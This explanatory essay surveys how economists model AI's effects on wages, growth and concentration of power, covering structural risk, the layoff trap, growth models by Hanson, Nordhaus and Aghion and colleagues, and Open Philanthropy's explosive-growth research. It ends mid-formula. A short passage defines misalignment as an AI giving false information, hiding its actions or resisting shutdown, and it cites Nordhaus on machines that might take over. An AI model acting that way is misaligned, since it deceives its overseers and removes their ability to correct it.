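# Economists and AI Risk: Labor, Growth and the Concentration of Power

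## What is a structural risk from AI, and where does economics come in?

A structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause harm by changing incentives and the balance of power, even if no system fails and nobody misuses one. Examples include widespread loss of wages and the concentration of wealth or political power in a few hands. Economists study such harms with models of production, pay and competition. AI risk researchers, who for years focused on faulty systems and malicious users, have increasingly borrowed those models.

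If AI could do most office work for less than the people who now do it, firms that switched to AI would cut their costs and take customers from firms that kept their staff, so all of them would end up switching. Most people would then lose their wages, even though the AI worked as its makers intended and nobody broke a law or made a mistake. They would also lose leverage, because an employer who needs no workers need not fear a strike, and a government that can tax machines depends less on the prosperity of its citizens. Some researchers expect this loss of influence to spread through the economy, culture and the state, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

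Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) formally model a version of this story in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their illustrative ratios, if a worker costs 100 and the AI that can do the same job costs 30, a layoff saves the firm 70. The worker finds other income worth 30 and so loses 70, half of which would have been spent on the same industry's products. The layoff therefore costs the industry 35 in sales. If there are ten equal firms, the firm that made the layoff loses only 3.5 of that, and its rivals lose the rest. The firm automates because it saves 70 and loses only 3.5. If the firms could decide together, they would weigh the 70 saved against the full 35 lost. Because each further task is harder to hand over to AI than the last, they would stop at about half the level of automation they reach when deciding separately.

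Each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so each one automates even if it foresees the fall in sales, and the owners end up poorer than if they had all held back. The excess automation grows with the number of competitors and vanishes under monopoly, since a single firm bears the whole loss. This establishes that such a trap is possible, but not how large it would be. The basic model fixes wages, covers one industry and assumes that owners spend none of their profits there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax these assumptions and still find excess automation. In a whole economy, however, owners do spend their profits on something, such as data centers, and a fall in one industry's sales does not necessarily mean a fall in sales across the economy.

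### Accident, misuse and structure

The vocabulary for such cases comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article on the law and security website Lawfare. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They observed that analysts were used to sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, usually with malice, as when someone fakes a video for political ends. An accident means that a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

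Both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies such as punishing the culprit or training the engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the chain of causes was often much longer. Their example was the European railroad system of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize all at once or not at all. According to one interpretation, which historians still dispute, this helped cause and widen the First World War, even though the railroads worked as their builders intended.

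They proposed adding a structural perspective, where "structure" means the environment people act in and the incentives they face. One of its two questions is how AI affects structure. Their main example was nuclear deterrence. If AI let one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its power to retaliate and escalate early in a crisis, perhaps without any AI weapon taking part. They then named two economic mechanisms. AI could lead to monopolistic markets if it brings increasing returns to scale, which favor big companies, and it could displace labor if it makes substituting capital for labor more attractive.

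The other question is how structure affects AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. At the time, the new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

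To tell when structure matters, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest imagining that one agent had behaved differently. If a better-motivated user or a more careful engineer would have made the harm much less likely, the misuse and accident perspectives work well. In many situations, though, the risk would stay about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. In the layoff example, if one of ten firms keeps its workers, the other nine still have the same incentive to dismiss theirs, and the firm that held back may not survive. Only a change in the rules that bind all ten makes much difference, which is why the article ends with a call for collective norms and institutions.

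Zwetsloot and Dafoe also called for social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists who then dominated AI policy. They complained that social scientists had been slow to take an interest in AI, with some exceptions, "especially within economics". The exception is understandable, because economists have long studied situations, such as pollution and overfishing, in which sensible individual choices add up to a bad result.

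### Do the categories overlap?

Classification is difficult because one event can belong in several categories. The Uber crash was an accident with a structural cause. A flood of machine-written misinformation is misuse, but part of the cause may be that researchers released the language model because publishing helped their careers.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that most of the risk AI poses to humanity's survival is structural, like the risk from climate change. In his view, the word "accident" excuses developers for dangers they should have foreseen, and "misuse" implies a villain when the main problem is that many people will accept some risk to everyone for a large gain to themselves. Several commenters disagreed. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still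 blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody was at fault. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some way of distinguishing an AI that kills people against its makers' wishes from one that does so because its makers wanted it to.

The best reply to the overlap objection is in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post by Jess Whittlestone and a co-author. They describe structure as a perspective on causes that people can apply to any harm, including accidents and misuse. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, takes a similar view, treating accidents and misuse as the most immediate causes in a chain that runs through a larger social and technical system. This answers the objection, but if any risk can have structural causes, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural. Whittlestone's co-author later added in the comments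 that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all together, and that it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be "mostly" responsible.

Some harms, however, can occur without malice or incompetence. Whittlestone and a co-author include monopolistic markets among them, and mass displacement of workers by AI that works as intended is another example. For these harms, "structural risk" can fairly name a type of risk as well as a perspective on risk.

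Later classifications have kept both the idea and the caveat. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), who include Dafoe, set out Google DeepMind's safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They define structural risks by almost the same test, as harms from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems that no change to a single person or system would have prevented. They leave these risks out of the plan because they think a developer can do little about dynamics that call for new norms or institutions. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and count labor market effects as systemic risks. Both groups warn that their categories can overlap.

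### AGI, transformative AI and misalignment

How far AI could displace labor depends on what it can do, and writers use several terms for AI far more capable than today's. For economic purposes, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the work people are paid for. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines it similarly, as AI that makes it feasible to perform all economically valuable work with computing resources. Other definitions are looser. Shah and colleagues plan for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Such systems would leave plumbers and nurses with much of their work.

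Transformative AI is a broader term. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could do this without matching people at everything, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what "comparable" would mean. Karnofsky had anticipated this problem and offered more concrete criteria. One is AI that can do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that account for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Some later authors define transformative AI by a rate of economic growth.

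A misaligned AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, and so may give false information, hide what it has done or resist being shut down. Misalignment usually counts as an accident risk, but it can have a structural cause when competition rewards developers for skimping on safety.

### A small economy

A made-up island can illustrate the economics. Its 100 workers and 200 machines produce 600 tonnes of food a year.

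A *production function* is a formula that gives output for any quantity of inputs, or factors of production. Let the island's be

Y = 9KL / (K + L)

where Y is output, K the number of machines (capital) and L the number of workers (labor). With 200 machines and 100 workers, 9 × 200 × 100 / 300 makes 600. Doubling both inputs doubles output, a property economists call constant returns to scale.

The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. A 101st worker would add about 4 tonnes and a 201st machine about 1 tonne. In a competitive market these amounts set pay, because if one employer offered a worker only 3 tonnes, another could offer 3.5 and still gain. So the workers earn 400 tonnes in total and the owners of the machines earn 200, which together make up the whole output. The *labor share* is the fraction of income that goes to workers, here two thirds.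 That is close to the share in rich countries, where capital's share has long stayed near one third, according to the survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020). A worker's marginal product is also a rough measure of their leverage, since it is what the island loses if they walk out.

Now suppose the islanders go from 200 machines to 500. The effect on workers depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is 2, firms use 2% more machines per worker when the price of machines falls 1% relative to labor. The table shows the effect of the added machines in three versions of the island, which all start with the same output and wage.

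| Elasticity of substitution | Output (tonnes) | Wage (tonnes) | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half (the formula above) | 750 | 6.25 | 83% |
| One | 814 | 5.43 | 67% |
| Infinite (machines are perfect substitutes) | 900 | 4.00 | 44% |

When the elasticity is below one, extra machines are of little use without people to run them. Labor becomes the scarce input, and its share of income rises. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, which people cannot easily replace with other goods. When food was much scarcer, people spent a larger part of their income on it. If machines and workers are perfect substitutes, each machine does a quarter of a worker's job. Wages stay at 4 tonnes no matter how many machines are added, but with 10,000 machines the labor share is below 4%.

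All three versions come from one family of formulas:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

Here ε is the elasticity, A is the efficiency of machines, and B is the efficiency of workers. In the limiting case where the elasticity is one, each input's share is constant.

Trammell and Korinek report that estimates from various times and places put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital below one. In that case, adding machines alone cannot keep an economy growing. The island with an elasticity of one half can never produce more than 900 tonnes with 100 workers, and the share of income that goes to machine owners should shrink as machines accumulate. That share did not shrink in real economies, and the standard explanation is that technology also made workers more productive. If each islander becomes two and a half times as effective while the number of machines grows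 from 200 to 500, output reaches 1,500 tonnes, the wage rises to 10 and the labor share is again two thirds. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it will continue to make workers more productive or turn machines into close substitutes for them.

On the island, extra machines never lower the wage, but they can when production needs another scarce input. Suppose output depends on land and work, with Y = 6√(land × work). A hundred hectares and 100 workers again yield 600 tonnes, of which workers get 3 tonnes each and landowners get 300 in all. Add 300 AI systems, each able to do exactly what one worker does. Output doubles to 1,200 tonnes, but the wage halves to 1.5 tonnes because four times as many workers, human and AI, now share the same land. Human workers receive 150 tonnes, an eighth of the total, while the owners of the AI receive 450 and the landowners 600.

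The landowners have done nothing to double their income, and the land would still be there if they earned nothing. Their 600 tonnes are *rent*, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. An owner can collect rent because the resource is scarce or because the owner has market power. The owners of the AI also collect rent for as long as something such as a chip shortage or a monopoly stops others from adding more systems.

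In the later version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that full automation of production would sharply reduce the labor share across the models they review, while wages could rise or fall, depending among other things on the importance of natural resources. *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes an earlier shift in the scarce input, from land to labor. Before industrialization, land was the most valuable resource and labor was worth little. Once machines and technology multiplied, labor became the bottleneck, and living standards in advanced economies have since risen about twentyfold.

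## What did growth economists first make of an economic singularity?

An economic singularity is a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. The idea came from mathematicians and computer scientists. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Most growth economists paid no attention, and in their standard models growth continued at a steady rate. The few who modeled a singularity disagreed about how likely it was, largely because they made different assumptions about how easily machines can replace people.

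### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

By September 1998, Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, had a model of economic growth with machine intelligence. He announced it on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998). The full paper followed as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Economists had known since David Ricardo in 1821 that machines able to do a worker's job could hurt workers, yet in practice machines had mostly raised the demand for labor. Hanson argues that a computer replaces the worker whose job it does but helps all other workers, because each job done well makes the other jobs more valuable. While computers do only a few jobs, the gains to other workers outweigh the losses to those replaced.

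In the simplest version of the model, output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labor can come from humans or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first such machines cost too much for anyone to build, and wages rise with output per person. But the price of computers halves every two years, and eventually a machine worker earns more than it costs. Investors then keep adding machine workers, and from that point human wages fall as fast as computer prices. They could fall below what a person needs to live on.

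The economy's growth rate is

g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology, n the growth of the human population and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5, γ at 0.02, a at 1% and n at 1.5%. Halving every two years makes p about 35%. The result is growth of 4.3% a year. Once machines can do all human work, labor's exponent passes from people to computers, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. The top of the fraction rises from 2% to 10%, because an input that gets cheaper every year has replaced one that grows slowly. The bottom falls from 0.48 to 0.23, because investors can now manufacture workers as well as equipment. Growth jumps to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

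People might still do well. If customers will always pay for some services only because a human provides them, and those services keep an exponent of 0.05, wages rise with output again and the economy doubles every 27 months. People who own a constant share of the capital also become rich, whatever happens to wages.

The rise to 45% depends on strong assumptions, including that firms can produce machine workers instantly and that computers keep getting cheaper at the same pace. Hanson also leaves out new kinds of jobs. But a version in which computers take over one type of job at a time gives similar results, and the change can still be quick. In one example, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. Hanson had separately extrapolated the history of world output and found a median date of about 2025 for output to start doubling every year or two. That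 had not happened by the end of 2026.

### Nordhaus's model

William Nordhaus of Yale, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, treated the singularity as a hypothesis that economists could test. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he noted that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by 53% a year since 1940. Cheaper computing need not speed up growth in the whole economy, because people also need physical goods such as food, and making these still takes labor, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how well information can substitute for these other inputs.

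In the model, output depends on information capital, such as computers and software, and on labor, which stands for every other input. The efficiency of information capital grows at a constant rate h. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs:

- Below one, labor becomes the bottleneck, and output per person stops growing.
- At exactly one, growth settles at a constant rate.
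- Above one, capital's share of income rises toward 100%, and growth accelerates without limit.

In the last case, the growth rate approaches h + s(Y/K), where s is the fraction of output that people save and Y/K is output per unit of capital. As capital becomes more efficient, Y/K keeps rising, so the growth rate does too. Better computers produce more output, and people invest part of that output in more computers.

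With an elasticity of 1.25 and h at 10% a year, growth in Nordhaus's simulation goes off the chart after about 70 years. Wages are growing by 200% a year in year 80, even though labor's share of income is vanishing. Wages fall in Hanson's model because machine workers are perfect substitutes for people, while Nordhaus's machines are good but imperfect substitutes, so extra machines still make each worker more productive.

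The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon had missed this possibility. He predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but expected no great acceleration in productivity. According to Nordhaus, Simon went wrong by assuming that capital's share of income would stay roughly constant.

### The tests

Nordhaus derived seven predictions from the theory and checked them against American data. Nordhaus (2017), a revision under the same title, dropped the tests of capital prices and wages and added the last two tests in the table.

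| If a singularity is approaching | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest | The share fell slightly, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises toward 100% | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
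| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| The capital stock grows ever faster than output | It grew more slowly than output | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012, but computing equipment slipped after 1990 | Positive |
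| Wage growth accelerates | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one | Estimates lie close to one, on either side | Ambiguous |
| Industries that use information technology show fast productivity growth, even if statisticians undercount the technology itself | No broad acceleration | Negative |

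Even the positive results implied a distant date. Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year. In the simulation, this happens once capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Nordhaus also warned that part of the rise in capital's share might reflect housing or measurement errors.

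The last test addresses a complaint from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. In the 2015 version, Nordhaus estimated that Americans' personal use of the internet was worth about $135 billion a year more than the statistics showed. Counting this extra value would have raised productivity growth since 1995 by only 0.04 percentage points a year.

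Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near", but called this tentative and invited others to repeat the tests as new data came in. The paper later appeared in a journal as Nordhaus (2021). In its introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, Nordhaus still calls the conclusion tentative and offers the tests as a source of early warning signs.

### What could the tests detect?

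In a forum thread named after the paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, one commenter raised the most important objection. The commenter argued that if AI starts to improve itself rapidly only after crossing some threshold, economic data from before then cannot show any sign of it.

In Hanson's simplest model, for example, growth stays at 4.3% until machine workers become worth building. Until then, wages rise in step with output per person, and each input's share of income is constant. An economist who ran Nordhaus's tests the year before the change would find no acceleration in productivity or wages and no rise in capital's share. The tests are suited to Nordhaus's own model, in which capital's share climbs for decades before growth takes off. The negative results are therefore good evidence that such a slow build-up was not far advanced by 2015, but very weak evidence about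 a break that had yet to begin.

The elasticity raises a similar problem, because past estimates reflect how well the machines of the time could replace workers, and better AI could change that. Nordhaus acknowledged that the elasticity need not be constant and appeared to have risen.

Hanson responded in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*, that the data had contradicted most of the model's predictions but that many other models of a singularity were possible. He challenged readers to find a simple one that fits the data better. On a forum popular with AI risk researchers, a participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?* thought that economic trends alone would justify putting the probability of a singularity by 2100 somewhat below 50%. They added that even a singularity a century away would be one of the most important facts about the future. How much weight to give past growth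 was also a central question in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021).

### Baumol's cost disease

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper that became a book chapter in 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. They wanted to explain why so much automation had left growth rates and capital's share of income fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Their answer relies on what economists call Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries that become more productive, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that are hard to improve take up more of it.

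Suppose an island has 100 workers and no machines, and its people always want one unit of nursing with each tonne of food. A worker can produce either a tonne of food or a unit of nursing in a year, so 50 people farm and 50 nurse. Then farming becomes more productive while nursing stays the same.

| Tonnes of food per farmer | Farmers | Nurses | Output (tonnes of food, each with a unit of nursing) |
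|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

A thousandfold improvement in farming does not quite double the island's output. If farm productivity doubles every ten years, output grows by 33% in the first decade, 20% in the second and 11% in the third. Food becomes almost free, and nearly all spending goes to nursing. If the islanders would readily accept more food in place of nursing, food would dominate the economy instead, and growth would speed up. In his first test, Nordhaus examined which of these patterns American consumers follow, and found a mild case of cost disease.

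Aghion and colleagues apply the same logic to tasks. Output requires many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. People do some and machines do the rest. Automating another task raises capital's share of income, but as machines accumulate, the things they make get cheaper, which lowers that share, and the two effects can balance. In one simulation, where firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth becomes steady and capital's share levels off at about one third. Workers still receive two thirds of income when they have almost no tasks left, because the few they have are essential. An economy on this path could come close to full automation without capital's share approaching the 80% that Nordhaus was watching for.

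The balance holds only if automation is the sole kind of technical progress and does not go too fast for the rate of investment. Otherwise growth, capital's share or both tend to rise.

AI can also automate research. If it takes over a fixed portion of research tasks, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, the economy gets a one-time boost but no lasting rise in its growth rate. If AI keeps taking over more of the tasks, a constant number of scientists can concentrate on the shrinking set that remains, and the growth rate is permanently higher.

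### When would growth explode?

Aghion and colleagues then distinguish between growth that accelerates forever and a mathematical singularity, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. If machines do every task in producing goods, capital alone produces output. Each improvement in technology raises the growth rate, so growth accelerates forever.

Full automation of research is more dramatic. In a simplified version, the stock of ideas A changes at the rate

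dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

where φ measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. If φ is above zero, A becomes infinite at time 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is its starting value. Starting from 1, that takes 2 units of time when φ is 0.5 and 10 when φ is 0.1. If φ is zero, growth is steady, and if it is negative, growth slows down.

An explosion requires automating every task when tasks are poor substitutes, but partial automation can be enough when the elasticity of substitution between them is exactly one. Suppose machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and φ in the corresponding equation is also one half. Output then becomes infinite in finite time if a 1% increase in the stock of ideas raises output by more than 0.5%. This happens because ideas raise output, part of the output becomes capital, and capital does more research. The result stands, although Charles Jones later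 marked a step in the published proof as wrong and credited Philip Trammell with a correct one.

An AI that improves its own intelligence would not necessarily cause an economic singularity, because production also depends on physical tasks. The AI would have to make those much more productive too.

Aghion and colleagues see three serious obstacles to a singularity: some essential task may resist automation, good ideas may run out even if researchers become cleverer, and physical laws may limit an essential input. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power plants, and economic growth has not accelerated. These obstacles make explosive growth less likely but do not rule it out, because nobody knows whether any essential task will remain impossible to automate. Charles Jones returned to the question in *A.I.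 and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), and later models develop the idea that the weakest link holds back the rest.

### What these economists wrote about danger

Hanson's warning is about wages. Once machines take their jobs, people can prosper only if they own capital, and Hanson's calculation assumes that their share of it stays constant. The model does not explain why much more numerous and productive machines, or the people who control them, would keep respecting that ownership.

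When Aghion and colleagues discuss singularities, they represent superintelligence as a rise in productivity, and the problems they list are reasons growth might not explode. They do consider some economic harms. Dominant online platforms may charge fees that discourage other firms from innovating, and poor countries that cannot afford the best machines may fall further behind.

Nordhaus went furthest. Adapting a phrase from Keynes, Nordhaus wrote of the "euthanasia of the laboring classes", meaning that nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Who those owners were would depend on politics as well as economics. They might be inventors, rich people who subvert institutions, or whoever controls the intelligent machines "before they take over". In a section of the 2015 version on "evil agents", Nordhaus added superintelligent machines to the list of humanity's possible adversaries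 and doubted that their sense of justice would resemble ours. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus called it "super-naïve" to rely on built-in rules against harming people, because a single unethical designer could leave them out.

These passages describe something close to misalignment, but they had no effect on the model, in which information capital produces output for its owners. Nordhaus also thought there would be time to prepare, because the end of labor's share was far off and would "flash warning signals". That is true if capital's share rises slowly over decades, as in Nordhaus's simulation. But if machines can take over half of all job types in four years, as in Hanson's example, most of the warning would come after the change had begun.

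## Why did a funder of AI-risk work turn to growth theory?

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funds causes including farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and AI safety. To decide how to divide its money among them, it wanted to know how soon and how much AI might transform the world. In 2020 its researcher Ajeya Cotra drafted a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. She worked mainly from estimates of the computation needed to match a human brain, but she defined transformative AI in economic terms.

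Cotra wanted to put a number on Karnofsky's comparison of transformative AI with the Industrial Revolution. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she explains that growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before that revolution to roughly 1% after it. By that standard, transformative AI should also make growth ten times faster, raising the growth of world output from 2 to 3% a year to 20 to 30%.

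Even China's economy averaged only 9.5% growth a year in its four fastest decades. If economists had good reason to expect world growth of about 3% a year until 2100, then transformative AI in Cotra's sense could not arrive this century, and her 80% estimate was far too high. Open Philanthropy set out to learn whether economists had good reason to expect this.

### Roodman's model of the very long run

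David Roodman, Cotra's colleague, began with the distant past. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assembled estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE, when perhaps 4 million people lived at bare subsistence, to 2019. Over that span the economy tended to grow faster as it got bigger. Without random shocks and depreciation, the relationship is

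growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is steady. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55. Each time the economy doubles, its growth rate then rises by 46%, and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 68 and the one after that 47. The intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 315 years.

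The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues noticed this oddity in 1960. They fitted a similar curve to world population and jokingly predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population's growth rate instead peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman added random shocks, which stand for events such as plagues and wars, so that the model produces a range of possible histories. He hoped this would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but starting from 2019, the chance of never reaching it is still practically zero, and the median date for reaching it is 2047.

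In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for general readers, Roodman (2020) shows why a larger economy might grow faster. The example economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to add one unit of each. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment also quadruples, so over the next generation each of the four rises from 2 units to 6. Tripling labor, capital and skills triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, to 36. In the generation after that, output grows 49-fold. If technology never improved, output would only double each generation.

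Technology has this effect because any number of people can use an idea without using it up. In the standard textbook model, growth stays steady because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society invests in it. Roodman's main theoretical point is that economists assume steady growth in such models rather than derive it, and that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration.

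He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output. When he adds natural resources that growth depletes, the boom in his simulation turns into a collapse.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and forecasting the next figure. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and since 1990 it has repeatedly been low relative to them. The model fits long-run history well but fails to predict both the Industrial Revolution and the recent slowdown, so it is a poor basis for a precise date such as 2047.

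### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Tom Davidson, another colleague, asked why the acceleration had stopped and whether AI could restart it. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) summarizes his answer for general readers. He calls growth explosive when world output rises by 30% a year, which doubles it every two to three years. At that pace, the change from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021 would have taken about four years.

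Davidson's explanation of the past starts with a small, poor population. Suppose that every 100 new ideas, such as better ways to farm, let the population double. The first 100 ideas take 3,000 years. The doubled population needs perhaps 1,000 years for the next 100, and after it doubles again, it needs 300. More ideas lead to more output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for this by comparing five regions that were long isolated from one another. The larger a region's population in 10,000 BCE, the more advanced its technology was in 1500, without exception.

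The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. New ideas still made people richer but no longer more numerous. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon afterwards and has stayed near 2% per person since about 1900. Even this steady pace has required an exponentially growing number of researchers, because each advance is harder to find than the last. The United Nations expects population growth to slow during this century, so Davidson thinks that without AI, economic growth is more likely to slow than to continue at its present rate.

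AI could restore this feedback loop. If AI systems can do whatever workers and researchers do, people can invest output in more AI systems, which produce more ideas, and those ideas raise output. A richer economy would then once again produce more labor.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, state the condition for this in a compact form. Growth accelerates if

β + r > 1

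Here β is the percentage by which output rises when every input that investment can increase grows by 1%, and r is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending grows by 1%. They take r to be about 0.32, from a well-known study of how ideas are getting harder to find. Today investment can add machines but not people, so β is close to capital's usual share of income, about one third. The sum of β and r is then 0.65, and growth does not accelerate. If investment can also add workers, in the form of AI, then β is about 1, because a second copy of every factory and its staff would double output, and the sum rises to 1.32. Growth would still accelerate if either ideas became a good deal harder to find or β fell to about 0.7.

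### Davidson's probabilities

Figures for ancient output are too rough to show how growth sped up in the past. In the full report, published by Coefficient Giving, Davidson notes that most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the Industrial Revolution, and that Roodman's missed forecasts support this view. But he argues that anyone who believes in jumps must still explain why there will not be another.

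Davidson also had to explain why other experts disagreed. In the best survey he could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But they had seen only twentieth-century data, nobody had asked them about AI, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. He accepted the negative results of Nordhaus's tests as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years, but not as a reason to doubt it after that.

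He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to cause explosive growth by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then do so at more than one third. Multiplying the two gives at least a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100. His central estimate was about 25%, which he called unstable. He saw at least a 25% chance, with a central estimate of about 40%, that growth would instead slow until the economy doubled only every 50 years or so.

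The first of these factors is a forecast about AI, which Davidson based partly on Cotra's own work. Growth theory therefore could not confirm her dates, but it could remove an objection to them by showing that economists had no strong reason to rule out 30% growth if AI could replace workers.

### What the economists said

Open Philanthropy asked economists to review the report and published their comments. The most searching came from Benjamin Jones, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Aghion and Charles Jones. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, he praised the report's balance but thought 30% growth "very unlikely".

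Davidson argued that because growth had risen tenfold before, from 0.3% to 3%, it could do so again. Jones first objected that the ratio depends on the starting point. If early growth was really 0.03%, there is a precedent for a hundredfold rise, and if it was zero, for an infinite one. History reliably shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss the 3% growth that later came. This is a fair answer to someone who calls 30% growth impossible, but it does not show that such growth is likely.

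Jones's main objection was about bottlenecks. Self-driving cars would save the labor of driving, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might worsen traffic. Faster trips would require inventing a faster way to travel, building it and scrapping the old one. Pilots, doctors and public-sector unions would resist losing their work. Research has bottlenecks too, since an AI with a new theory of physics might have to wait years for a bigger particle collider to test it.

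Davidson thought there was more room before such limits applied. Some people already consume over $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average world income is about $10,000. If AI let everyone consume that much within 18 years, the economy would grow 30% a year, even without any new kind of product. Jones objected that poor countries mostly stay poor because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and saw no argument that AI would solve these problems.

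They also disagreed about a calculation. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, Jones estimated that income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson's answer was that output would quadruple. The gap depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If people keep doing the same work as before, output rises by a factor of

f^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

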